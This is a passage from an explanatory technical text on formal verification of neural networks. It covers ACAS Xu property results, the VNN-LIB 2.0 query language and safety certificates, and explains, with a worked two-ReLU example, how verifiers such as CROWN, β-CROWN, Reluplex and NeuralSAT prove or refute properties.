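The system's developers had presented it as safe, but there were 47 refutations, none of which is a collision. Most concern property 2, which Katz and colleagues found violated on 35 of the 36 networks they tried. These violations later turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advice, so an aircraft that is already turning may get advice to continue even when the intruder is far away. The competition refuted the property on 34 of these 36 networks. Rounding errors in Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues could limit but not rule out, may explain the difference of one.

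The competition also refuted property 2 on five networks that Katz and colleagues had not included, all of which apply when the aircraft's previous advice was "clear of conflict". A tendency to repeat the previous advice cannot explain these violations, because it would favour "clear of conflict". They look more like real flaws, although the intruder is still more than nine nautical miles away.

The six refutations of properties 3 and 4 are weak evidence about safety. They come from the three networks that handle a previous advice of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Katz and colleagues had exempted only these three networks from the two properties, presumably because "clear of conflict" can be sensible when the intruder is straight ahead but at a very different altitude.

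Property 7 requires the network for the largest vertical separation never to advise a strong turn within its operating range. Reluplex could neither prove nor disprove it, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 8 requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when the vertical separation is large and the previous advice was "weak left". After 11 hours, Reluplex found a counterexample on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

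### Proofs about one step

The 139 proofs don't show whether aircraft collide either. Each of the ten properties describes a single run of a network, but in flight a network runs again a second later, after the aircraft has turned and the situation has changed. Bak and Tran set out to analyse this whole loop under assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

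Their method works backward from collisions. They count a state as unsafe if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. From each group of unsafe states, they calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, keep only the positions in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there, and repeat. If this backward path reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, an ordinary encounter can end in a collision. To keep the calculation manageable, they round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. When the rounded system was unsafe, they made the grid finer until they found cases in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide.

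The prototype is unsafe even under favourable conditions, even though the proofs of property 3 are correct. Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe with tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed.

### Other forms of property

Most ACAS Xu properties were written for a particular kind of encounter. Other requirements lead to formulas of a different shape.

Local robustness can be specified with just an example and a radius, without describing a situation. The query sets a lower and an upper bound on every input value, or 6,144 bounds for a CIFAR-10 image, and lists the nine wrong classes as alternatives. Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on an ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary points with five radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At three points they proved robustness for all five radii. At another they proved it for 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05. They concluded that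 the acceptable radius would have to be set separately for each point, which requires human judgement because the verifier cannot determine what is acceptable.

Monotonicity says that the output must not fall when the input rises:

x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Before running a search, a database estimates how many records will match, and some researchers use neural networks for this. Widening a search can never reduce the number of matches, so the estimate should not fall either. This requirement follows from what a search is, so stating it takes no labeled examples. But it compares two runs of the same network, so it is more awkward to write than a condition on one run.

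An if-then property requires a network's output to fall within a given range whenever its inputs fall within given ranges. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks to VNN-COMP that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from a series of sensor readings, so that mechanics can replace parts when needed rather than on a fixed schedule. The if-then properties for these networks set an expected range for the estimate, given ranges for the readings. An engineer who knows how the component wears can write such a rule directly. The benchmark also has robustness properties, in which 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40%, and monotonicity properties. Ladner and colleagues report 62 instances, of which the leading verifiers proved 45 and refuted 17.

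A safety certificate comes closest to solving the problem that Bak and Tran exposed. It is a function V, in this case a neural network, that marks some states of a machine as safe. Let c(x) ≤ 0 mean that state x obeys the safety rule, and let F(x) be the state one step later, with the controller in charge. Then the certificate needs two conditions, for every x:

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ c(x) ≤ 0

V(x) ≤ 0 ⇒ V(F(x)) ≤ 0

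Suppose a cart must not run off the end of its track. A cart one centimetre from the end and moving fast towards it still obeys the rule but will break it a moment later, so the second condition prevents V from marking that state as safe. If the cart starts in a marked state, the second condition ensures that every later state is also marked, and the first ensures that all marked states obey the rule. Proving these two single-step conditions therefore guarantees that the cart stays on the track for any number of steps.

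The cersyve benchmark consists of certificates like this for common control tasks in which two to six numbers describe the state. Its properties cover an entire bounded state space, and each network file includes the machine's dynamics and its controller, so an ordinary verifier can check the properties. In 2026 the best verifiers proved six of the 12 certificates and refuted the other six. A proof still depends on the accuracy of F, because if the real cart brakes more slowly than the model predicts, the certificate may mark unsafe states as safe.

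### What VNN-LIB 1.0 lacked

VNN-LIB made it possible to give every verifier the same query, but its first version was loosely defined. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes four faults in that version.

The query language had no formal grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs accepted different variants of the language. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and it could not specify what kind of numbers a query used. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no exact rule for turning a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody could prove that a verifier answered the question in the file.

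The second fault led to odd workarounds. To compare two networks, or two runs of one network, researchers had to merge them into a single file and verify that, so the file they verified was not the one that would run in the product. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft, where the permitted output depends on the input. The language couldn't express this, so the benchmark's network has an added connection that copies its inputs to its outputs. In a power-grid benchmark, the network includes sines and cosines because VNN-LIB had none.

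### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

A query in the new version specifies which version it uses, declares its networks, and then lists its assertions. Each declaration gives the network's name and the shape and number type of its inputs and outputs. A query can also refer to values inside a network.

If a query can declare several networks, monotonicity no longer needs a merged file. The query declares one network and a second equal to it, and the verifier searches for a pair of inputs where the second input is larger but its output is smaller. Because the networks are declared equal, the verifier can reuse calculations about one for the other. A query can also declare two networks with the same structure but different weights, which is useful for checking that a network still behaves the same way after retraining or after its weights are stored with less precision.

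VNN-COMP 2026 included both kinds of query for ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances with networks of the same structure, proving 46 and refuting four. Five verifiers attempted the 50 monotonicity instances, and four of the verifiers refuted all 50. As with property 2, someone who knows aircraft would have to judge whether those failures matter.

VNN-LIB 2.0 uses number types to deal with the rounding problem from the first section. A query can use the number type the network actually uses, such as 32-bit floating point, or the type "real", which explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding. Roy and colleagues accept that an answer using "real" may be wrong for the running program, but they kept the option because many existing verifiers work only this way, and banning them would have been no improvement. Types may not be mixed, so comparing a 16-bit number with a 32-bit number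 is an error.

Defining the semantics of VNN-LIB was harder, because a query refers to a network stored in a separate file. That file is usually in ONNX, the common format for exchanging trained networks, which has no formal semantics. A working group began defining one for part of the format in 2024 but has not announced a release date. ONNX also changes regularly, and nobody wanted to issue a new version of VNN-LIB with every change.

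Roy and colleagues solved this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything VNN-LIB needs to know about a network format. It includes the available number types, the values each type can hold, the function a given network file computes, and how addition and comparison work on those numbers. VNN-LIB defines everything else in terms of that list. Given the networks, a query then means one precise thing:

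there are inputs for which every assertion is true

If a future version of ONNX adds a new number type, only the network theory has to change. The verifier reads the version from the network file, and it should report an error if two files in the same query use different versions. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make sure its parts fit together.

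This includes ONNX in the definition but does not supply the missing semantics. Until someone specifies exactly what each ONNX operation computes, a query about floating-point numbers has a precise form but still relies on an informal description of the network. The new language also adds no arithmetic operations, so the power-grid benchmark would still need to compute its sines and cosines inside the network.

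Within months, every benchmark in the competition's main track was available in VNN-LIB 2.0, and the organisers want to drop the old version in 2027.

### Concepts without a formula

The main objection to formal properties is that most of what people want from a neural network can't be written as inequalities. In ACAS Xu, "distant" can be written as a number of feet because one of the inputs is a distance. But the inputs to a camera system are brightness values, and no formula over them defines "pedestrian". A better specification language does not help, since VNN-LIB 2.0 can only express conditions on a network's inputs, outputs or intermediate values.

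Local robustness avoids the problem by relying on a person's judgement that a photograph shows a pedestrian, but it extends that label only to near-copies of the photograph. Some researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. The property in the MetaRoom benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues include, covers the images a camera would record if it moved or turned slightly in a real room. The movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, and the turns are 0.00025 degrees.

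Another approach is to generate the images with a second network. In one benchmark, a generator network produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, the requested distance and four numbers that vary the scene, so "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" can again be written as a simple range of inputs. The property requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance. The two best verifiers proved eight of the 21 instances and refuted 12. But these results cover only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include fog or a vehicle on its side. A refutation also doesn't show which network made the error, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

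Language is harder still, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark, by Marco Casadio and colleagues, uses two collections of sentences. One is about people asking a chatbot whether it is human, which European law requires it to answer truthfully. The other is about requests for medical advice, where a bad answer could do harm. In each, a small network has to recognise the relevant sentences, which the benchmark calls positive.

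A language model called Sentence-BERT first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that the network takes as input. Similar sentences should have embeddings that are close together. In safeNLP, each embedding has 30 numbers. For each positive sentence, the benchmark uses variations that were meant to keep its meaning, produced by changing characters, replacing words and having another language model rephrase it. The property is that the network classifies as positive every point in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variations.

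"A question about whether the chatbot is human" thus becomes 30 pairs of bounds, which form a formal property that verifiers can handle. In 2026, two verifiers settled all 1,080 instances within 20 seconds each. They proved 418 and refuted 662, even though the networks had been trained specifically to resist attacks inside the boxes these bounds define.

The verdicts are harder to apply to sentences because the problem people care about differs from the space in which they verify it. Researchers call this mismatch the embedding gap, and it affects both verdicts. A counterexample is a point in the box that the network misclassifies, but there may be no sentence with that embedding, so the 662 refutations cannot be counted as 662 questions that would fool a chatbot. A box with 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and nearly all of the box contains none of the variations used to define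 it.

The proof covers only embeddings inside the box, so it doesn't apply to a new way of asking the question whose embedding is outside it. If a sentence with a different meaning has an embedding inside the box, the proof guarantees that the network will get that sentence wrong.

Casadio and colleagues have tried to narrow the gap with better boxes. The usual choice is a cube of fixed size around each sentence, regardless of how sentences with the same meaning are spread out. A box fitted to those variations is long in the directions in which they differ and thin in the others, so it contains less irrelevant space. Researchers can test the remaining gap by writing new sentences, computing their embeddings, and counting how many paraphrases fall outside the box and how many unrelated sentences fall inside. This would show how well the box represents the meaning, but with the same limits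 as any test set.

They also suggest a modest use for such a network, as a filter that screens inputs to a larger language system. The verifier then has to handle only about 4,000 parameters, no matter how complicated the larger system is. But the proof does not cover Sentence-BERT, and replacing it with a newer model would require redrawing every box.

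## How a verifier proves or refutes a property

One line of arithmetic was enough to reach the unsat verdict for the two-input network in the first section. On larger networks, the same arithmetic often gives limits too loose to prove the property. A network with two ReLUs is enough to show why this happens and what verifiers do about it.

### A proof by hand

The network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

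z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Its largest possible output is 2, which it gives whenever x₁ = 1. Suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 2.5.

The quickest method works out a range for each number separately. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper bound of 4 is correct but too high to prove the property. The method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, so it allows both to be 2 at once, even though h₁ can be 2 only when x₂ is 1 and h₂ can be 2 only when x₂ is −1.

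A better method keeps the inputs in the calculation by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never goes below it. Between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 does this. It touches the ReLU at both ends and is 1 too high in the middle, at z = 0. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

This time x₂ cancels out. The result proves y ≤ 3 but still not y ≤ 2.5. It doesn't give a counterexample either, because the limit reaches 3 at x₁ = 1, where the network's real output is 2.

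Finally, the verifier splits the problem into cases by the signs of z₁ and z₂. Once the sign of z is known, ReLU(z) is either z or 0, so the verifier doesn't need an approximate line.

| Case | Output | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ < 0 | y = h₂ | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ < 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | y ≤ 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 | y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ | y ≤ 2 |

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y ≤ 2.5 holds. Splitting on both signs could have produced four cases, but the first case didn't need a second split because the simple range for h₂ was already low enough.

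The property y ≤ 1.99 is false, since the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, but random testing would probably miss this. The violations form a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1 that covers only about 0.25% of the input square, so 100 uniform random tests would all pass with a probability of about 0.9975¹⁰⁰, or 78%.

PGD, the gradient-based attack described earlier, does far better here. If at least one ReLU is on at the starting point, following the gradient leads to x₁ = 1. The search gets stuck only if it starts in the quarter of the square where both ReLUs are off, so a few random starts are almost certain to find a violation. Many verifiers run an attack like this before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal verifier that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs a PGD search and then two versions of the straight-line method, and it answers "unknown" if none of these settles the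 property.

### Bounds for a network of any size

The first method is called interval bound propagation. Suppose each value hᵢ in one layer lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, and the next layer computes z = b + Σ wᵢhᵢ. The lower limit for z takes the smallest value of each term:

lower limit = b + (sum of wᵢlᵢ over positive weights) + (sum of wᵢuᵢ over negative weights)

The formula for the upper limit is the same, with the l's and u's swapped. Applying a ReLU to a range from l to u gives a range from max(0, l) to max(0, u). A verifier repeats these two steps up to the output, which takes little more work than running the network twice. But each layer adds to the overestimate, so the final range of a deep network is often far too wide.

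The straight-line method in its general form is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced. It first sorts the ReLUs by the range of their inputs. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it always outputs 0. These ReLUs are stable and need no approximation. A ReLU whose input can have either sign is unstable, and CROWN encloses it between two lines:

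αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is the z/2 + 1 of the example.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive weight with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative weight with its lower line. This leaves a linear expression in the z's of the last hidden layer. Each z is itself a weighted sum of the ReLUs one layer earlier, so CROWN substitutes that sum and repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain:

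f(x) ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c

If each input can move by at most ε from a starting point x₀, the highest value of such an expression is its value at x₀ plus ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|). In the example, a₁ = 1, a₂ = 0, c = 2, the starting point is (0, 0) and ε = 1, so the highest value is 2 + 1 × (1 + 0) = 3.

Because the lines depend on l and u, CROWN has to run the whole procedure for each hidden layer before it reaches the output. For m layers of n units, the work grows as m²n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. At the time, Reluplex could need hours for a network of 300. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, as long as two lines can enclose the curve.

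The slope of the lower line, α, can be any value from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the line and the ReLU. The smallest area does not always give the best final limit, though. In the hand example, u and |l| are equal, so the rule sets both α's to 1 and the lower limit becomes y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. Setting both α's to 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact and matches the result from plain intervals. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts all the α's by gradient ascent to improve the final limit. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid line, so the verifier can stop adjusting at any time and the limit will still be correct.

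### Branch and bound

No choice of lines proves y ≤ 2.5 over the whole square in the hand example with a single pass. Branch and bound turns the case-splitting step into a general procedure:

1. Compute a limit for the whole problem, and stop if it proves the property.
2. Otherwise choose an unstable ReLU and make two cases, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0.
3. Compute a limit for each case, and discard the cases in which it proves the property.
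4. Keep splitting the remaining cases until none is left or one of them yields a counterexample.

A network has a finite number of ReLUs, and once the sign of each ReLU's input is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. The procedure therefore eventually proves or refutes the property, provided the method that computes the limits can solve these linear cases exactly.

A verifier can also split the input region. In the hand example, intervals give y ≤ 2 + w on a strip in which x₂ varies by w, so four strips with w = 0.5 are enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. Proving y ≤ 2.01 this way takes 200 strips, and a proof of y ≤ 2 would never finish, although splitting on the signs proves it at once. Input splitting works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. For an image with 3,072 colour values, halving every input range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a verifier from the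 French research institute CEA-List, uses input splitting on small problems and ReLU splitting on larger networks.

Plain CROWN has a weakness when it splits on ReLUs. It maximises over a box, but a condition such as z₁ ≤ 0 cuts the box diagonally, and CROWN cannot use that condition to exclude inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with a second set of adjustable numbers, the β's. Suppose that a deeper layer in the hand example needs an upper limit for 2x₁ + x₂ in the case z₁ ≤ 0. Subtracting βz₁ with β ≥ 0 can only raise the expression, because z₁ is not positive, so

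2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂)

With β = 0, the limit over the box is 3. With β = 1, the right-hand side is x₁ and the limit falls to 1, which is the true maximum in this case. As with α, any permitted value of β gives a correct limit, and the verifier searches for a good value by gradient ascent.

The β's also matter for completeness. Splitting on many ReLUs produces some cases whose conditions contradict each other, so no input satisfies them. Plain CROWN cannot always detect the contradiction, so branch and bound can end up with a case it can neither discard nor split further. In β-CROWN, increasing the β's in such a case lowers the limit indefinitely, which reveals the contradiction. Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with branch and bound is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

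On one handwritten-digit classifier, plain CROWN proved robustness for 1.0% of 200 test images, taking 0.1 seconds per image. β-CROWN with branch and bound proved it for 70.5%, taking 21 seconds per image. No verifier could have exceeded 76.5%, because the network misclassified the remaining images or an attack succeeded on them.

### How many cases there can be

A network with n unstable ReLUs can have 2ⁿ combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network, but actual proofs need far fewer. When Katz and colleagues proved property 1 on 41 of these networks, Reluplex made about 37,000 splits per network. They found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the ranges enough to fix the signs of all the others.

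The number of unstable ReLUs depends on the size of the input region as well as the network. If the hand example limits x₁ to between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ to between −0.4 and 0.4, both z's are at least 0.1 and the verifier doesn't need to split. This is why local robustness is usually easier to prove for a small perturbation radius. Some training methods also make networks easier to verify.

In the worst case, however, the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a method that always finds one quickly would also solve a huge family of famously hard problems, for which nobody knows a fast method. Katz and colleagues showed this with 3-SAT, a standard member of that family. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. If 1 stands for true and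 0 for false, one ReLU can compute this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

A clause's result is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up the results of n clauses can output n only if some assignment of true or false to the variables makes the whole formula true. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

The published proof had gaps. A network's inputs can be fractions, so Katz and colleagues added a condition meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but as printed the condition also allows 0.5. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 works, because between 0 and 1 the equation holds only at the two ends. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) points out another gap: the proof sets no bound on how many digits a counterexample might need. Checking a proposed combination of signs avoids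 that problem, because the problem is linear once the signs are fixed. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired the proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even with one hidden layer and a single output.

ReLUs make verification hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a network without them computes a linear function, so verifying it takes only a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The hard cases do not depend on perfectly chosen weights, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026).

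Verification is easier when a network has few inputs, because most combinations of signs then cannot occur. With two inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs, each ReLU switches on or off along one straight line, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions. A verifier could check every region. The number of regions rises steeply with the number of inputs, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about hard problems, no method can substantially reduce how fast the work grows with the number of inputs in the worst case, compared with this brute-force search. Practical verifiers depend on real networks being easier to verify than the worst case.

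### Mixed-integer programming

Researchers can also hand the problem to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a list of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. To describe h = ReLU(z), give the ReLU a switch b that must be 0 or 1, and choose a constant M that is larger than z can ever be in either direction:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b), h ≤ Mb

If b = 1, these conditions force h = z, and if b = 0, they force h = 0. A solver that finds the highest y under these conditions either proves or refutes the property, so the method is complete.

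Solvers do this with their own form of branch and bound. They first let each b take fractional values, which makes the problem linear, and then fix the switches one at a time. A larger M loosens the bound from the first step. In the hand example, M = 2 is enough, and with fractional switches the conditions reduce to h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same line as before, so the solver starts from y ≤ 3. With M = 10, it starts from y ≤ 11. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programming on small networks, therefore runs α-CROWN first to find a tight range for every ReLU.

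Katz and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, each of which had a solution. It solved three within a second but did not solve the other five within four hours. According to its logs, it was fast when it could avoid splitting and timed out whenever it had to split.

### From Reluplex to NeuralSAT

Reluplex solved all eight of those queries, each in 93 seconds or less. It is an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that combines true-or-false logic with a specialised procedure for another domain, here arithmetic. Katz and colleagues extended the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear conditions, so that it could postpone decisions about ReLUs. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU relation between them, then repairs the violations one by one.

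A search for an input with y ≥ 1.99 in the hand example could start with all variables at 0. This makes y too small, so the program raises h₁ to 1.99. Then h₁ no longer matches z₁, which is still 0, so the program raises z₁ to 1.99 too. That requires x₁ + x₂ = 1.99, and the program sets x₁ to 1 and x₂ to 0.99. This makes z₂ equal to 0.01, so h₂ must also be 0.01. All the constraints now hold and y is 2, so the program has found the counterexample (1, 0.99) without splitting. Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times, which limits splitting to the ReLUs that repeatedly need repair. It is complete because it can still split on every ReLU in the worst case.

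*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, which gives each ReLU a true-or-false variable for "on" or "off" and records a rule when a guess fails. To prove y ≤ 2.5 in the hand example, it might first guess that h₁ is off. Then y is at most 2, so no counterexample has h₁ off, and the program adds the rule "h₁ is on". It adds the rule "h₂ is on" in the same way. With both on, y = 2x₁ ≤ 2, so no counterexample exists and the verdict is unsat.

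This is the same as branch and bound in such a small network, but it has an advantage in larger ones. Suppose the program has made eight guesses, reaches a contradiction, and finds that only the second and seventh guesses caused it. The rule "not both of these" excludes a quarter of all combinations, including many that the program has not reached yet. NeuralSAT can also abandon all its guesses and start again in a different order while keeping the rules. On one difficult verification benchmark, learning rules and restarting raised the number of properties it could prove by 53%. Duong and colleagues argue that Reluplex lost most of this benefit by handling the splits inside its arithmetic procedure. NeuralSAT's arithmetic is also different, because it computes most of its limits with the same kind of linear bounds as CROWN.

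### Zonotopes and star sets

The remaining methods push a whole set of inputs forward through the network. A zonotope describes a set as a centre plus a number of directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. In the hand example the coefficients e₁ and e₂ are simply the two inputs, so z₁ = e₁ + e₂ and z₂ = e₁ − e₂. Unlike an interval, this description retains the fact that both depend on the same e₂. A layer's multiplications and additions turn one zonotope into another exactly. An unstable ReLU does not, so the verifier adds a new coefficient to cover the error. For inputs from −2 to 2, the usual choice is

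h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₃/2

and likewise for h₂ with e₄. The sum is y = e₁ + 1 + e₃/2 + e₄/2, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is the same as the one from straight lines.

A star set adds linear conditions on the coefficients, such as e₁ + e₂ ≥ 0, so a verifier can cut a set in two at a ReLU and describe both parts exactly. In exact mode, the verifier does this at every unstable ReLU and gets a list of stars whose union is exactly the set of outputs the network can produce. In approximate mode, it keeps a single star and encloses each ReLU between lines. NNV, a star-set verifier from Vanderbilt University, can use exact mode to draw the full set of counterexamples. For y ≤ 1.99 in the hand example, this set would be the thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1. NNV also has a statistical method for networks too large for exact or approximate mode, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

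*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes the developers' own descriptions of several of these verifiers. PyRAT combines zonotopes with branch and bound and is complete for ReLU networks. The star-set verifier nnenum starts with rough sets and moves to more exact ones when necessary, which also makes it complete.

| Method | Best limit on y in the example | Complete for ReLU networks? |
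|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 4 | No |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | 3 | No |
| Zonotopes or approximate star sets | 3 | No |
| β-CROWN with branch and bound | 2 | Yes |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2 | Yes |
| Reluplex and NeuralSAT | 2 | Yes |
| Exact star sets | 2 | Yes |

The last column is valid only for exact arithmetic, although most of these programs round their numbers. It also applies only to ReLUs and other functions made of straight pieces. Splitting the range of a sigmoid makes the enclosing lines fit better, but the curve never becomes straight, so a verifier may keep splitting without reaching a verdict.

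Current verifiers combine these methods. Vibecheck, for example, uses zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, adjustable lines in the style of α-CROWN, and its own branch and bound. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

### What graphics processors changed

Before β-CROWN, branch and bound usually relied on a linear programming solver to compute the limit for each case. These solvers take the split conditions fully into account, but they are slow and hard to run in parallel. β-CROWN uses bound propagation instead, which consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Graphics processors (GPUs) do this best, and one GPU can process thousands of cases together. Wang and colleagues proved that, with the best α's and β's and the same ranges for the hidden layers, β-CROWN gives exactly the same limit as the linear program.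 It can also improve those ranges as it runs, which the linear program cannot do.

They compared verifiers on 100 robustness properties of a CIFAR-10 network, with an hour for each:

| Verifier | Average time | Average number of cases | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, BaBSR splitting rule | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR splitting rule | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| β-CROWN, FSB splitting rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

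BaBSR and FSB are rules for choosing which ReLU to split next. BaBSR quickly estimates how much each split would improve the limit. FSB takes the most promising candidates, computes actual limits for them, and picks the best. With the same rule, β-CROWN processed about 5,000 times as many cases per second as the older program. Some of that difference comes from hardware, because the older program's figures come from its developers, who used different machines. Switching to FSB then cut the number of cases by more than half, so the choice of splits still matters when each case takes little time.

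According to Brix and colleagues, every team in the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, used CPUs. By 2022, the top three teams all used GPUs and branch and bound.

### Cutting planes, clipping and input refinement

Faster hardware doesn't stop the number of cases from doubling with each further split, so much of the recent work tries to avoid splits. One way is to add cutting planes, extra linear conditions that every real input satisfies but that exclude some of the impossible values the straight lines allow. CROWN's lines treat each ReLU separately, whereas a cutting plane can link several. In the hand example, the condition

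h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1

holds for every input, because y always equals x₁ plus the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Adding it gives y ≤ 2 immediately, with no splitting at all. The difficulty in a real network is finding such conditions. One extension of CROWN, GCP-CROWN, takes them from a mixed-integer solver, and a newer one, BICCOS, derives them from cases that branch and bound has already settled.

Clipping makes better use of limits that were not quite good enough. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, observed that a failed bound often proves the property for part of the input region. In the hand example, y ≤ x₁ + 2 already proves y ≤ 2.5 wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, so the verifier can clip that part off and continue with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. In the smaller region, z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes 0.8z + 0.4, and

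y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4

This proves y ≤ 2.5 without splitting on either ReLU.

Zhou and colleagues built two versions of clipping. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box, as in this example, and then updates all the hidden ranges with little computation. Complete clipping keeps the exact, possibly slanted boundary and uses it to recompute the ranges of selected ReLUs, which is more accurate but takes longer. They wrote a GPU routine for this recomputation that was more than 880 times faster per round than Gurobi, with about the same accuracy.

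They measured both versions as additions to α,β-CROWN on three verification benchmarks. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers, and nn4sys contains networks for computer systems such as databases:

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
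| nn4sys | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on lsnc but saved only 27% of the time, because each remaining case took longer. On nn4sys it nearly doubled the time. Its benefit was clearer on two very hard tasks about the stability of a flying quadrotor. α,β-CROWN without clipping finished neither within three days. With complete clipping, it proved one in 22 hours and the other in 29. With relaxed clipping, it took 58 hours to prove the first and did not finish the second.

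CORA, a zonotope verifier from the Technical University of Munich, uses a related method called input refinement. It works backward from the unsafe outputs to find which inputs could still lead to them, encloses those inputs in a smaller set, and repeats the process on that set. It also splits on inputs and ReLUs along the way.

A verifier can prove more properties by combining cutting planes with clipping. On oval22, a verification benchmark of image classifiers, β-CROWN alone proved 20 properties out of at most 29 that could be true. Adding BICCOS's cutting planes raised the count to 25, and adding clipping as well raised it to 27. The gains were proportionally smaller on a larger network that sorts images into 100 classes, where β-CROWN proved 119 properties, BICCOS 121, and BICCOS with clipping 131. Attacks had failed to refute 168 of that network's properties, so 37 remained undecided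 even with both methods.

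## Checking the verifier's verdict

A verifier that returns sat also supplies a counterexample, which anyone with the network can check by running the network on that input. In the previous section's two-ReLU example, (1, 0) is a counterexample to the property y ≤ 1.99. An unsat verdict usually comes with nothing to check, so users have to trust the verifier unless it records the steps of its proof.

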